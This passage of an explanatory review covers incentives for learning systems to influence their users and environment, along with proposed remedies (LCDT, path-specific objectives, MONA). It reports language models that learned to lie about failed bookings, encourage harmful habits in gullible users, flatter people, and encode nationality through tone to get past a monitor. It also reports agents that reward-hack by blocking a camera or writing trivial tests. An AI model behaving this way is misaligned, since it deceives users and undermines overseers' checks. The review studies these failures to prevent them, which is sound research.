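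Ordinary gradient learners almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Learners in large populations with short intervals between replacements often failed, making the dishonest prediction in the first test and cooperating with their future selves in the second, although each one's learning rule still ignored the future.

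The outer loop avoids the problem of Demski's parasites because it selects among whole learners, so the same learner takes both the loss and the gain. A learner that gives up a little accuracy now keeps the easier environment it has made, and its score at the next comparison includes the benefit.

A longer horizon can't be the full explanation, because learners also failed when the outer loop compared them after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop also picks up a correlation: an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round, so it tends to be in a good situation. In their example, five cooperators each earn 0. One switches to defection, earns 0.5 and is copied over another agent. The copy also earns 0.5, because its environment still reflects the previous agent's cooperation, but the original now faces the result of its own defection and earns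 −0.5. Defectors don't take over because they do well only until they face the results of their own defection.

Control experiments separated the two explanations. When the outer loop was a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained on total reward over an interval, agents cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step. The correlation also caused failures without any outer loop. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it. With a discount factor of zero, 10 of 30 Q-learning agents came to cooperate most of the time, and runs of 50,000 steps showed the same persistent failures as runs of 3,000. When such an agent switches to defection, its first defection follows a cooperation and earns a reward of 0.5, but each later one follows a defection and earns −0.5. Its estimate for defection therefore falls, and it goes back to cooperating. These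 failures occurred only when agents started with one artificial memory of defection and an initial state of cooperation; otherwise, every agent learned to defect. Even so, setting the discount factor to zero doesn't guarantee that an agent will behave as if it ignores the future.

### Swapping the environments

The researchers' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that gives up reward to improve its surroundings then leaves the improvement to the next learner, whose score rises in comparison. The learners that benefit this way act as the parasites that Demski's argument relies on. Context swapping reduced manipulative behaviour in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary learners, although with ten learners and comparisons after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. It also prevented all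 the Q-learning failures.

Context swapping failed in a more realistic simulation. Krueger and colleagues modelled a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article to a user raised that user type's interest in similar articles, and users visited more often when they liked what they saw. A small neural network learned to predict clicks, with and without population-based training, in 20 trials each. Population-based training compared 20 learners every ten steps and selected the most accurate.

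Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, usually until only one type remained. Some of this shift is built into the simulation, so the researchers compared learners at equal accuracy. Above 60 percent accuracy, population-based training changed users more than ordinary training did, and below that it changed them less. The researchers think only fairly strong predictors could exploit the incentive to change users.

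Moving the learners between copies of the news service didn't noticeably reduce the change in users when the outer loop was running, and without the outer loop it mainly made learning harder. The copies had drifted apart, so a recommender that suited one audience didn't suit another. This is a serious limitation, because real audiences differ from the start. The result itself also depends on the simulation's assumptions, since it held only when the user types began in roughly equal numbers and the mix of users shifted faster than their interests.

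The researchers acknowledge that the simulation is crude, but engineers do run outer loops in practice. A company that tests several recommenders on separate groups of users for months and keeps the one with the highest engagement at the end selects for influence on those users, even if each recommender trains only on the next click. Randomly reassigning users among the versions every day would work somewhat like context swapping, but it would also make long-term effects harder to see, and the company may have good reasons to measure them.

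### Language models

A language model's basic training is supervised and teaches it to predict the next word of existing text. If people wrote that text before the model existed, the model's predictions can't alter it, so training can't reward the model for influencing the data. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls such training consequence-blind, but notes that this assumption partly fails once models train on text that other language models have written or influenced. The paper also argues, as Hubinger does, that a short-sighted training goal doesn't guarantee short-sighted computation inside the model.

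*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* applies the prisoner's dilemma test to language models. The paper suggests that a system that pursues incentives to influence its environment might seek power, or deceive or manipulate people. The test is harder to interpret with language models than with Krueger and colleagues' agents, which had a single adjustable number and no other experience. A language model's training text includes a lot about the prisoner's dilemma, so the model might cooperate because people in that text recommend it. It might also defect in a game it recognizes as a test and still influence people elsewhere.

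Trivedi and colleagues object to the whole usual training sequence. Developers train a model on a fixed body of text, refine it against a frozen model of what people like, and measure it on fixed tests. None of these react to the model, but after release, people, institutions and other AI systems do. The more aggressively a system exploits patterns in past data, the faster others adapt and make those patterns obsolete. A stop-gradient removes the incentive to steer these reactions, but the system still causes them. Retraining on the resulting data makes that influence part of the next model, and choosing among retrained models by how well they do with users adds an outer loop.

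## Assistants trained on their users' reactions

A chatbot's users can close such a loop without noticing. They react to its replies, for instance by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the developer trains the next version on those reactions. These ratings are free and come from the people the product is for. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A user, by contrast, has often revealed a good deal about themselves by the time they click.

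What the training holds fixed depends on its unit. Let $x_t$ be the conversation up to the user's $t$-th message, $y_t$ the model's reply, and $r$ the user's rating of that reply. Single-reply training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x_t, y_t)\,]$$

with $x_t$ taken as given. The algorithm ignores what the reply does to the user's next message, so the model earns nothing for softening up a user now to get a better rating later. But the user rates the reply after reading it, and nothing blocks the path from the reply, through the user's beliefs and mood, to that rating. A reply that pleases by misleading scores as well as one that pleases by helping.

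Training over whole conversations maximizes $\mathbb{E}\,[\sum_t r(x_t, y_t)]$ and lets the user's next message $x_{t+1}$ depend on the reply $y_t$. An early reply then gets credit for later ratings, including any it earned by changing what the user believes or wants. This training still treats how people answer and rate as a fixed part of the environment, and it leaves out whatever happens after the conversation ends.

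Developers can unintentionally lengthen the horizon over which a system optimizes. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video by the expected length of the whole viewing session. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove that repeatedly deploying such a system and refitting its predictions is equivalent to reinforcement learning over whole sessions, if the predictions are accurate enough. In practice, predictions are less accurate and audiences change, so the equivalence is only approximate.

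### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams and colleagues tested what this kind of training does to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training. Other language models wrote about 128,000 opening situations, played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained the model on the top-rated sixteenth as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones. In two-turn conversations, each reply received the conversation's average rating, so the model was trained on whole conversations, though very short ones.

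| Setting | Turns | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | 1 | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | 2 | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the booking |
| Advice on trying something risky | 2 | Having taken the risk and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took the risk |
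| Political questions | 1 | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The researchers found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. The simulations make the strong assumptions that the booking tool always fails and that risky choices always turn out pleasantly. They show what training on such ratings can produce, but not how often real users give them.

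In therapy-style chats, most people would probably not reward encouragement to keep gambling. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the simulated users into a gullible group, who rewarded such encouragement, and an independent group, who preferred sound advice. A short profile described each user's character. Even when only 2 percent of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This avoided the lower ratings that the other 98 percent would have given if the model had encouraged them too.

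The model could identify exploitable users without the word "gullible" in their profiles. When the groups differed only in favourite colour, it learned to treat users who liked red as the exploitable ones, and learned this faster than before. When the researchers made the opening messages identical and split users evenly between the groups, the model had to tell them apart from the conversation itself. With these weaker cues, it behaved harmfully with 75 percent of the exploitable users and 20 percent of the others, who would never have rewarded the harmful behaviour.

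### Safeguards that missed it

The researchers first tried mixing standard safety examples into every round. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy-style chats, even when those examples made up to 75 percent of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity.

Those tests were poor at detecting the behaviour anyway. Training on exploitable ratings often left the scores unchanged, and the model that targeted the 2 percent scored the same as the original. A general test rarely contains the cues that set off the behaviour. Someone who knows the training situations can look for it there, but an outside evaluator usually doesn't know them.

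Next, Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, remove harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions, including one that scored harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Screening often helped, but no version was clearly best. In therapy-style chats, the screen caught most of the bad replies, but the model still learned to encourage harmful habits from the borderline cases that got through. In the booking task, screening stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned instead to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in that weather. The screen let this through, and a user would be less likely to catch it than a lie.

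Later work has mostly studied related questions rather than repeating the experiment. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studies the misalignment that emerges when language models compete for audiences. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can spread false information through a model's replies to everyone. In that case the user is the shaper and the model is the naive learner. Repeating the original experiment with real people would mean deploying increasingly harmful models to collect ratings, which Williams and colleagues considered costly and ethically doubtful. They point instead to a user study by Wen and colleagues, which found similar effects in lower-stakes tasks with human annotators.

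### Influence that training rewards and influence that a model plans

All of these results can occur without the model intending to manipulate anyone. The training method explored only by random sampling. Some replies happened to play down a risk, those replies got better ratings, and training made similar ones more common. Even the switch from lying about bookings to discouraging them, which looks deliberate, can be explained by training that kept selecting among the replies that passed the screen.

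Dezfouli and colleagues' program, by contrast, chose each reward using a running estimate of what the participant had learned. A language model that plans its influence within a conversation would similarly predict how the user will react to different replies and choose one for the reaction. Carroll and colleagues deliberately define incentives for influence broadly enough to cover both cases, along with pure side effects. Their example of a side effect is a system that is rewarded in training only for acting randomly. If random behaviour happens to change people, the objective leads to influence that neither the system nor anyone else was aiming for.

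Williams and colleagues looked for planning by letting a trained model write out its reasoning privately before answering. They gave it the same user with and without gullible traits. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it often showed a willingness to deceive the user for the user's own benefit. Openly harmful motives were rare.

This is weak evidence of planning, because written reasoning need not reflect the process that produces an answer. Here it supported whatever training had rewarded, even if that meant misreading the user's situation. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", after the human habit of finding arguments for what one already wants to do. The model had never written such reasoning during training, so training had not directly selected the justifications. A better test would be whether the model invents new tactics, without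 further training, when the ones it learned no longer work. The harmful habits did carry over between related situations, and often between the four settings, but a general tendency to please could explain that as well as a plan could.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separately measures whether a model tries to manipulate people and whether it succeeds. Its experiments cover public policy, finance and health, with participants in the United States, Britain and India.

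### Whose preferences should score the outcome

Williams and colleagues call what their models learned "feedback gaming", because the models exploited flaws in users' ratings and probably didn't change what users valued. An assistant that does change what people value raises a more basic problem, which Carroll and colleagues illustrate with a man named Bob and an assistant that can show him conspiracy theories. Bob comes to believe the theories when the assistant shows them to him, and returns to his original outlook when it stops.

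The original Bob scores each step without conspiracy theories at 10 and each step with them at −100. Bob the believer scores these steps at −100 and 100, respectively. The three-step totals therefore depend on which Bob does the scoring.

| Who scores the three steps | Never show them | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 |
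| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

In the second row, the original Bob scores the first step at −100, and the converted Bob scores the next two at 100 each. Over only two steps, the total would be 0, compared with 20 for leaving Bob alone, so the incentive to convert him appears at the third step. In the last row, the incentive exists from the first step because the converted Bob approves of his own conversion.

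Existing training methods that sum ratings given after every turn of a conversation resemble the second row. Those that use a single rating at the end resemble the third, and so does ordinary single-reply training, because people judge a reply after reading all of it. The first row has a drawback too. If Bob already believes the theories when the assistant learns his preferences, that objective keeps him believing them. A therapy chatbot that relied on its client's initial outlook might likewise encourage the unhealthy thinking that led the client to seek therapy.

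The scores alone are not enough to decide which row is right. Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same scores. When Diana is tired, she does not want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she has energy, she is glad of the nudges. Many people who want Bob left alone would be less sure about Diana.

Even if the scores are accurate, a larger total is better for Bob only on the assumption that a point means the same to both Bobs. Carroll and colleagues show where this assumption can lead, using the example of a person who prefers, under either of two outlooks, that the system do nothing. Under the first outlook, the person scores doing nothing at 5 and being influenced at 0. Influence brings about the second outlook, under which the scores are 25 and 20. Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50, while influencing the person in every step but the last earns 185.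 Adding up scores as they occur therefore favours a policy that the person opposes under both outlooks.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be much use. The most cautious objective permits only behaviour that every version of the person considers at least as good as having no system. It protects Bob, but it also forbids the trainer from ever nudging Diana. With a chatbot, it is hard to say how the person's outlook would have developed without the system. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

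### The flattering GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that gave this kind of feedback more weight. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and the release finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

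The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This is the company's own diagnosis of several changes made at once, so it can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the click-based signal.

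The account also describes training on single replies, in which the developer presents a prompt, rates the model's responses and makes the better-rated ones more likely. If the developer used only this method, the training could not have rewarded the model for making users angrier or more impulsive over time, but it could have rewarded the model for agreeing with an angry message in its next reply.

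The checks before release also relied on users' approval. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and the company released the update based on the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision. Choosing between versions by how users react is an outer loop like the one Krueger and colleagues studied. It might have corrected the training signal, but here both favoured the same behaviour.

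In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. That should help with influence that people come to regret. Carroll and colleagues use the example of clickbait, which wins a click now but reduces trust later, and a longer horizon includes that loss. But a longer horizon also includes the later satisfaction of someone whom the system has changed, which is how converting Bob came to be rewarded. OpenAI also committed to test for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release. These measures avoid the difficulty because they don't depend on users' satisfaction.

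### What assistants do to the people who use them

Sycophantic advice can move people away from their initial leanings. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 participants made decisions drawn from 30 tasks, including investing, giving money away and judging probabilities. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was sycophantic, raising 63 percent more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Yet it moved people away from their leanings, bringing opposed groups 0.22 standard deviations closer, and made them slightly more accurate on tasks with a right answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed by Conlon and Schwardmann, 82 percent had expected the opposite.

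Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that useful information in the replies outweighed the flattery. When they told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, much of the moderating effect disappeared, but people still did not become more extreme than those without a chatbot. Participants also found the more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable.

These were single conversations about well-defined choices with real payoffs. Results are less reassuring where people are developing an idea or describing a quarrel:

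- In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule with the help of a popular chatbot. Its default replies made them more confident but brought them no closer to the truth.
- *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model were less willing to repair it than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more likely to say they would return.

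The second finding may depend on the comparison used. Conlon and Schwardmann object that this work compared a flattering AI with one designed not to flatter, and had no group that decided without AI.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on effects that build up over time. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to none. For three weeks, those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day. By the end, people with the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, but they did not spend less time with other people.

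These effects are small, and the researchers had treated the satisfaction measure as exploratory. Still, the study distinguishes changes in preferences from changes in behaviour, and it finds more change in preferences. The researchers instructed the AI to be sycophantic, so the study tests the effects of sycophancy, not whether training produces it. Unlike many commercial assistants, the AI kept no memory between conversations. In a separate test, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

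Knowing that a chatbot might be sycophantic gives users some protection. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated users who update their beliefs perfectly rationally. Those who suspected sycophancy ended up with confident false beliefs much less often, because they soon recognized it when a chatbot always agreed with them. But they still formed such beliefs more often than when the chatbot's errors were unrelated to their views.

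People act on assistants' advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which participants reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. It also cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with poor justifications.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of ordinary use, covering 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to disempower the user, for example by confirming a belief that others were persecuting them, or by writing a personal message in full that the user then seemed to send unchanged. The rate was much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and the potential for such harm had grown over time. The researchers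 measured this potential from transcripts and could not follow people afterwards. Users gave conversations with potential to disempower them higher approval ratings than others, so training on approval alone would teach the model to have more of them.

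## Agents built to leave people's responses out of their plans

The screen that Williams and colleagues applied to their training conversations could stop only the manipulation it detected. Another approach is to make sure an agent gains nothing by influencing people, whether or not the influence would be detected. Designers have tried to do this through the agent's decision rule, its objective, and its training.

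### An agent that assumes it influences nobody

In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021), Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger changed the agent's decision rule to prevent deception. They doubted that anyone could define deception well enough to forbid it directly, so they looked for a broader restriction that would rule it out along with some harmless behaviour. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent traces the effects of each action through a causal diagram and picks the action with the best results. Under "lonely" CDT, or LCDT, the agent first deletes the links through which its action would affect any other agent's decision.

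Suppose a shop's sales program can describe a phone accurately or exaggerate. Customers buy 30 percent of the time after an accurate description and 80 percent of the time after an exaggerated one. The program scores 10 points for a sale and 1 point for accuracy. The causal diagram has arrows from the program's choice to the customer's decision, from the customer's decision to the score, and directly from the program's choice to the score.

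An ordinary causal reasoner uses all three arrows. LCDT works as follows:

1. Mark the points in the diagram that are agents' decisions, here the program's and the customer's.
2. On every path from the program's choice to another decision, delete the last arrow. Here that is the arrow to the customer.
3. Replace the customer's decision with a forecast that doesn't depend on the program's choice. To get one, LCDT averages over a fixed prior guess about what the program will do. If the guess is fifty-fifty, the forecast is that the customer buys 55 percent of the time.
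4. Choose the best action in the altered diagram.

| Description | Customers who really buy | Score expected by CDT | Score expected by LCDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 30% | 4 | **6.5** |
| Exaggerated | 80% | **8** | 5.5 |

Unlike the CDT program, the LCDT program doesn't exaggerate. It expects 6.5 points but gets 4, because its forecast of the customer's behavior leaves out the customer's response to its choice.

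The prior guess makes no difference here because it changes both of LCDT's figures equally. Shimi and Hubinger don't say how an agent should calculate it, and it doesn't affect the choice in any of their test problems. It can matter in other cases. Suppose the exaggerated description also promoted a model that earned 2 more points per sale. An LCDT program with the fifty-fifty guess would exaggerate, because it would expect 6.6 points from exaggerating and 6.5 from being accurate. If its prior guess were that it is 90 percent likely to be accurate, it would expect 4.2 points from exaggerating and 4.5 from being accurate, so it would stay accurate. LCDT therefore removes the incentive to exaggerate in order to change the customer's mind but leaves any other incentives in place.

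LCDT holds other agents' actions fixed, which is stricter than Nash play. An LCDT agent therefore defects against tit-for-tat in every round, however patient it is, and misses the gains from cooperation.

In return for this loss, the agent doesn't hide its aims. In one of Shimi and Hubinger's test problems, an agent doesn't know whether it is in training, where an overseer sees its action, or already deployed. If it misbehaves in training, it gets 1 point and the game ends. If it behaves well, it moves on to deployment, where misbehaving earns 4 points. An agent that planned ahead would do best to misbehave five times in eight, averaging about 1.56 points, because good behaviour sometimes gets it past the overseer. An LCDT agent ignores its effect on the overseer and always misbehaves. Hubinger explained in the comments that LCDT is meant to produce an agent that misbehaves in training if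 it would misbehave later, rather than a well-behaved one, so that developers can see the problem and correct it.

### Objections to LCDT

An LCDT agent has no reason to ask a person to open a door, since it doesn't expect the request to have any effect. If its reward is a person's approval, every action looks equally good to it. Shimi and Hubinger accept this limitation and propose using LCDT for imitation instead. The agent would predict what a trustworthy decision-maker would do and do the same, so it would have no need to influence that decision-maker. The decision-maker they prefer is HCH, an imaginary person who can pass parts of a question to copies of themselves, who can do the same. An agent imitating HCH would be deceptive if HCH were, and Shimi was less convinced than Hubinger that HCH would never be deceptive.

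LCDT also depends on which parts of the world are marked as agents. If the machine models a person as a large collection of cells and signals, none of which is marked as an agent, LCDT deletes nothing and doesn't stop the machine from deceiving that person. Shimi and Hubinger hope that systems trained on human text will learn the concept of an agent without special effort, because so much of the text relies on it. They also suggest training the machine to copy the human tendency to see agents everywhere, which would err on the safe side. A commenter thought that a capable enough system would get around the label by finding inputs to "deterministic biological neural nets" that produced its intended results. Shimi replied that the machine must know when it is splitting an agent into parts, and still believe that it can't influence the whole. Nobody in the discussion knew how to guarantee that.

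Joe Collman, another commenter, raised other objections. Suppose a person is choosing between two buttons and the machine swaps the wiring. The machine has changed only what the person's decision does, and LCDT leaves that link intact. Shimi replied that the machine would have no reason to conceal the swap, so developers would catch it in training. Collman agreed that it wouldn't try to hide, but pointed out that developers would correct only the swaps they noticed, and the rest would remain. This seems to me the most serious of the objections, because Shimi and Hubinger wanted a safeguard that didn't depend on spotting manipulation.

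LCDT can also require inconsistent beliefs. If the machine burns a person's kite, it must still predict that the person will steer the kite left or right, with the same odds as before. Another commenter, who had designed similar agents, compared the predicted person to a mime holding a string attached to nothing. The machine could still score each action, but the scores might be poor guides. Hubinger accepted this because the machine holds the false beliefs only while it chooses an action, and it learns with an accurate model of the world.

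Collman then suggested that such a machine might delete itself to free up disk space, since it assumes that its future self will produce the same output anyway. More generally, it would accept any amount of harm that reaches people through their own or others' decisions in exchange for a tiny gain elsewhere. Hubinger replied that an imitator of HCH would avoid this, because HCH wouldn't delete itself. But an accurate simulation of HCH may contain parts that count as agents, and the machine would then misjudge every adjustment it made to them. Hubinger called this a real concern. The machine might be able to simulate an agent without using any agents inside the simulation, but doing so efficiently may be impossible.

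### Removing the reward that flows through one variable

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, changed the agent's objective rather than its beliefs. They focused on what they call delicate parts of the world, such as a person's political views. It is hard to write a reward that specifies which political views are desirable, and an agent with a reason to change them can easily do damage. They therefore designed the objective so that the agent has no incentive to change those views.

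An agent has an incentive to control something if a path in the causal diagram leads from its action, through that thing, to its reward. To remove the incentive, the designer calculates the reward as if the delicate variable had developed the way it would have under some default action. If $a$ is the agent's action, $\bar a$ the default and $Z$ the delicate variable, an ordinary agent maximizes $R(a, Z(a))$ and the restricted agent maximizes

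$$R\big(a, Z(\bar a)\big).$$

If the delicate variable in the phone shop is the customer's opinion of the phone, and the accurate description is the default, the program scores both descriptions as if 30 percent of customers bought. The accurate description gets 4 points and the exaggerated one gets 3. The program could still count extra sales from faster delivery, because these don't depend on the customer's opinion of the phone. An LCDT program would ignore those sales too.

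Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes and collects 10. If the person's position is the delicate variable and is frozen at "on the path", the agent expects nothing from the short path and takes the long one. The agent still adapts to accidents. The researchers made it act at random a tenth of the time, so it sometimes pushed the person by mistake. Once the person was in the river, it took the short path, and its average score rose to 1.43.

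They then reused Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, treating users' interests as the delicate variable and their loyalty to the service as fair game. The researchers applied the restricted objective to the score that population-based training used to pick winners, and compared three ways of filling in the default:

- simulating what random recommendations would have done to users' interests;
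- assuming that each user's favourite topic gradually became more of a favourite;
- keeping interests as they were at the start.

Across 100 runs, all three slowed the change in users' interests, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15 percent extra training time. Context swapping, the remedy Krueger and colleagues had proposed, slowed the change at first but eventually led to more change, because the recommenders became more accurate.

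Users' interests still changed under every method. Even random recommendations shifted them somewhat, and accurate ones shifted them faster by showing people the same topics more often. The restricted agent had no incentive to change users' interests, but it did so as a side effect of serving them well. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore also require the delicate variable to be stable, meaning that behaviour not aimed at changing it is unlikely to harm it. A stable variable may still be vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. They suggest that political views might be stable, since people already withstand pressure from many directions, but they note that this could fail if the articles a user finds most interesting happen to be the ones that would radicalize them. Carroll and colleagues' broad definition of influence incentives includes such side effects, but the control incentives that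 this method removes do not.

The method also needs someone to choose the delicate variables, which is a moral decision. If a tutoring program's designer protected everything a student believes, the program would get no credit for teaching. The designer could easily protect political beliefs and leave arithmetic unprotected, but history lessons would be harder to classify. The designer then has to draw the causal diagram, and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that the right one for a particular training setup is often ambiguous. The designer must also observe things like beliefs and estimate what would have happened under the default. For effects that unfold over more than one step, experiments alone can't provide that estimate, so the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions.

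*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* distinguishes removing an incentive, for instance by limiting what a system can affect, from hiding it by optimizing with a causal model that omits some of the system's effects on users. LCDT and path-specific objectives both hide the incentive in this sense. Influencing people would still benefit the agent, but its calculations leave that benefit out.

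### Training each step on an overseer's judgement

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) worked on training agents to avoid reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They were most worried about hacks that take several steps, because early steps can weaken the checks on later ones and people may not understand the plan well enough to object.

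Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", credits it only with

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must give this judgement without seeing what the action led to. The agent can still learn the early steps of a long plan, but only if the overseer can see why they are good ones. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that, under this objective, an agent has an incentive to control its immediate result and the approval it receives, but no later state or reward.

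They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same feedback for both, in three settings:

- **Writing code.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then a program to pass them. A second model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times. Asked for a sorting program, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests and higher on hidden, thorough ones.
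- **Deciding loans.** The model summarized an application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the "right" answer, while an applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1. The ordinary model beat that by describing English applicants more negatively than identical Welsh ones, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. The MONA model stayed at about the honest maximum, and changing an applicant's stated nationality didn't affect its decisions.
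- **Pushing boxes.** An agent on a small grid should push one box into a hole, after which a camera ends the game. With a long enough planning horizon, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push in both. With MONA it pushed in one.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures for the box game from the original researchers' published data. A neural network with ordinary training hacked the game 91.5 percent of the time. With MONA, the network never hacked it and behaved as intended 99.9 percent of the time.

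The loan experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a hidden code between steps, but it is weaker evidence that the monitor caused the model to hide the information. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still conveyed nationality through tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

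### Where the overseer's judgement comes from

MONA's protection depends on approval that is not based on outcomes. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested a version in which a frozen copy of the model decided each loan from the summary, and the result served as the summary's approval. The summarizing model soon learned to use tone as a code to sway the frozen one, and nationality affected decisions again. The frozen model was a follower with a fixed policy, and rewarding the summarizer for the follower's responses taught the summarizer to lead. The researchers warn that approval from prediction markets could fail similarly, because traders who noticed the code would correctly forecast a high reward and so approve of it.

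An overseer that predicts outcomes instead of observing them has to predict well. In the box game, the approval came from a perfect solution to the task, which no real overseer has. Heath replaced that solution with a classifier trained on sample games to tell intended behaviour from hacking. In the best version, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and mostly ran each setting once. An agent that usually fails at the task gets few chances to hack, so the lack of hacking is weak evidence of safety.

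MONA does not prevent manipulation within a single step. The agent still benefits from persuading the overseer that its current action is a good one, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues say that MONA can't cure sycophancy in individual replies. Nor would it have helped with Williams and colleagues' therapy-style chats, which lasted one turn. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues reply that overseers can detect tricks within one step more easily than tricks spread over many, provided that designers keep the steps small enough to judge. This is a fair point about code or loans, but it is less reassuring when the overseer is also the person the agent is influencing, because a user who has been flattered then judges whether the flattery was a good step.

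The restriction also reduces performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who couldn't see its point wouldn't have approved it, so MONA would probably never have taught it. An agent trained with MONA can still surpass its overseer. If the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do from each position, an agent that optimizes it perfectly does at least as well as the expert and sometimes better, because it can improve on the expert's choice at every step. The researchers considered MONA unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended closer monitoring first. They intended it for later systems whose strategies people can't follow.

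Cooperation between agents might suffer as well, but the one test was inconclusive. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues had two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, with each valuing the item more highly in half of them. By taking turns, each agent could win its half for a penny, at the seller's expense. Agents trained with MONA, which learned from one auction at a time, reached the Nash equilibrium and bid up to their limits. Agents trained the ordinary way tried colluding, and some signalled their limits through the size of their opening bids, but they ended up at the same equilibrium. The researchers attribute the failure to keep colluding to the learning setup.

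Unlike an LCDT agent, a MONA agent doesn't need false beliefs. It may know exactly how its action will affect people later, but its training gives it no credit for the effect.

### Whether a capable system would keep the restriction

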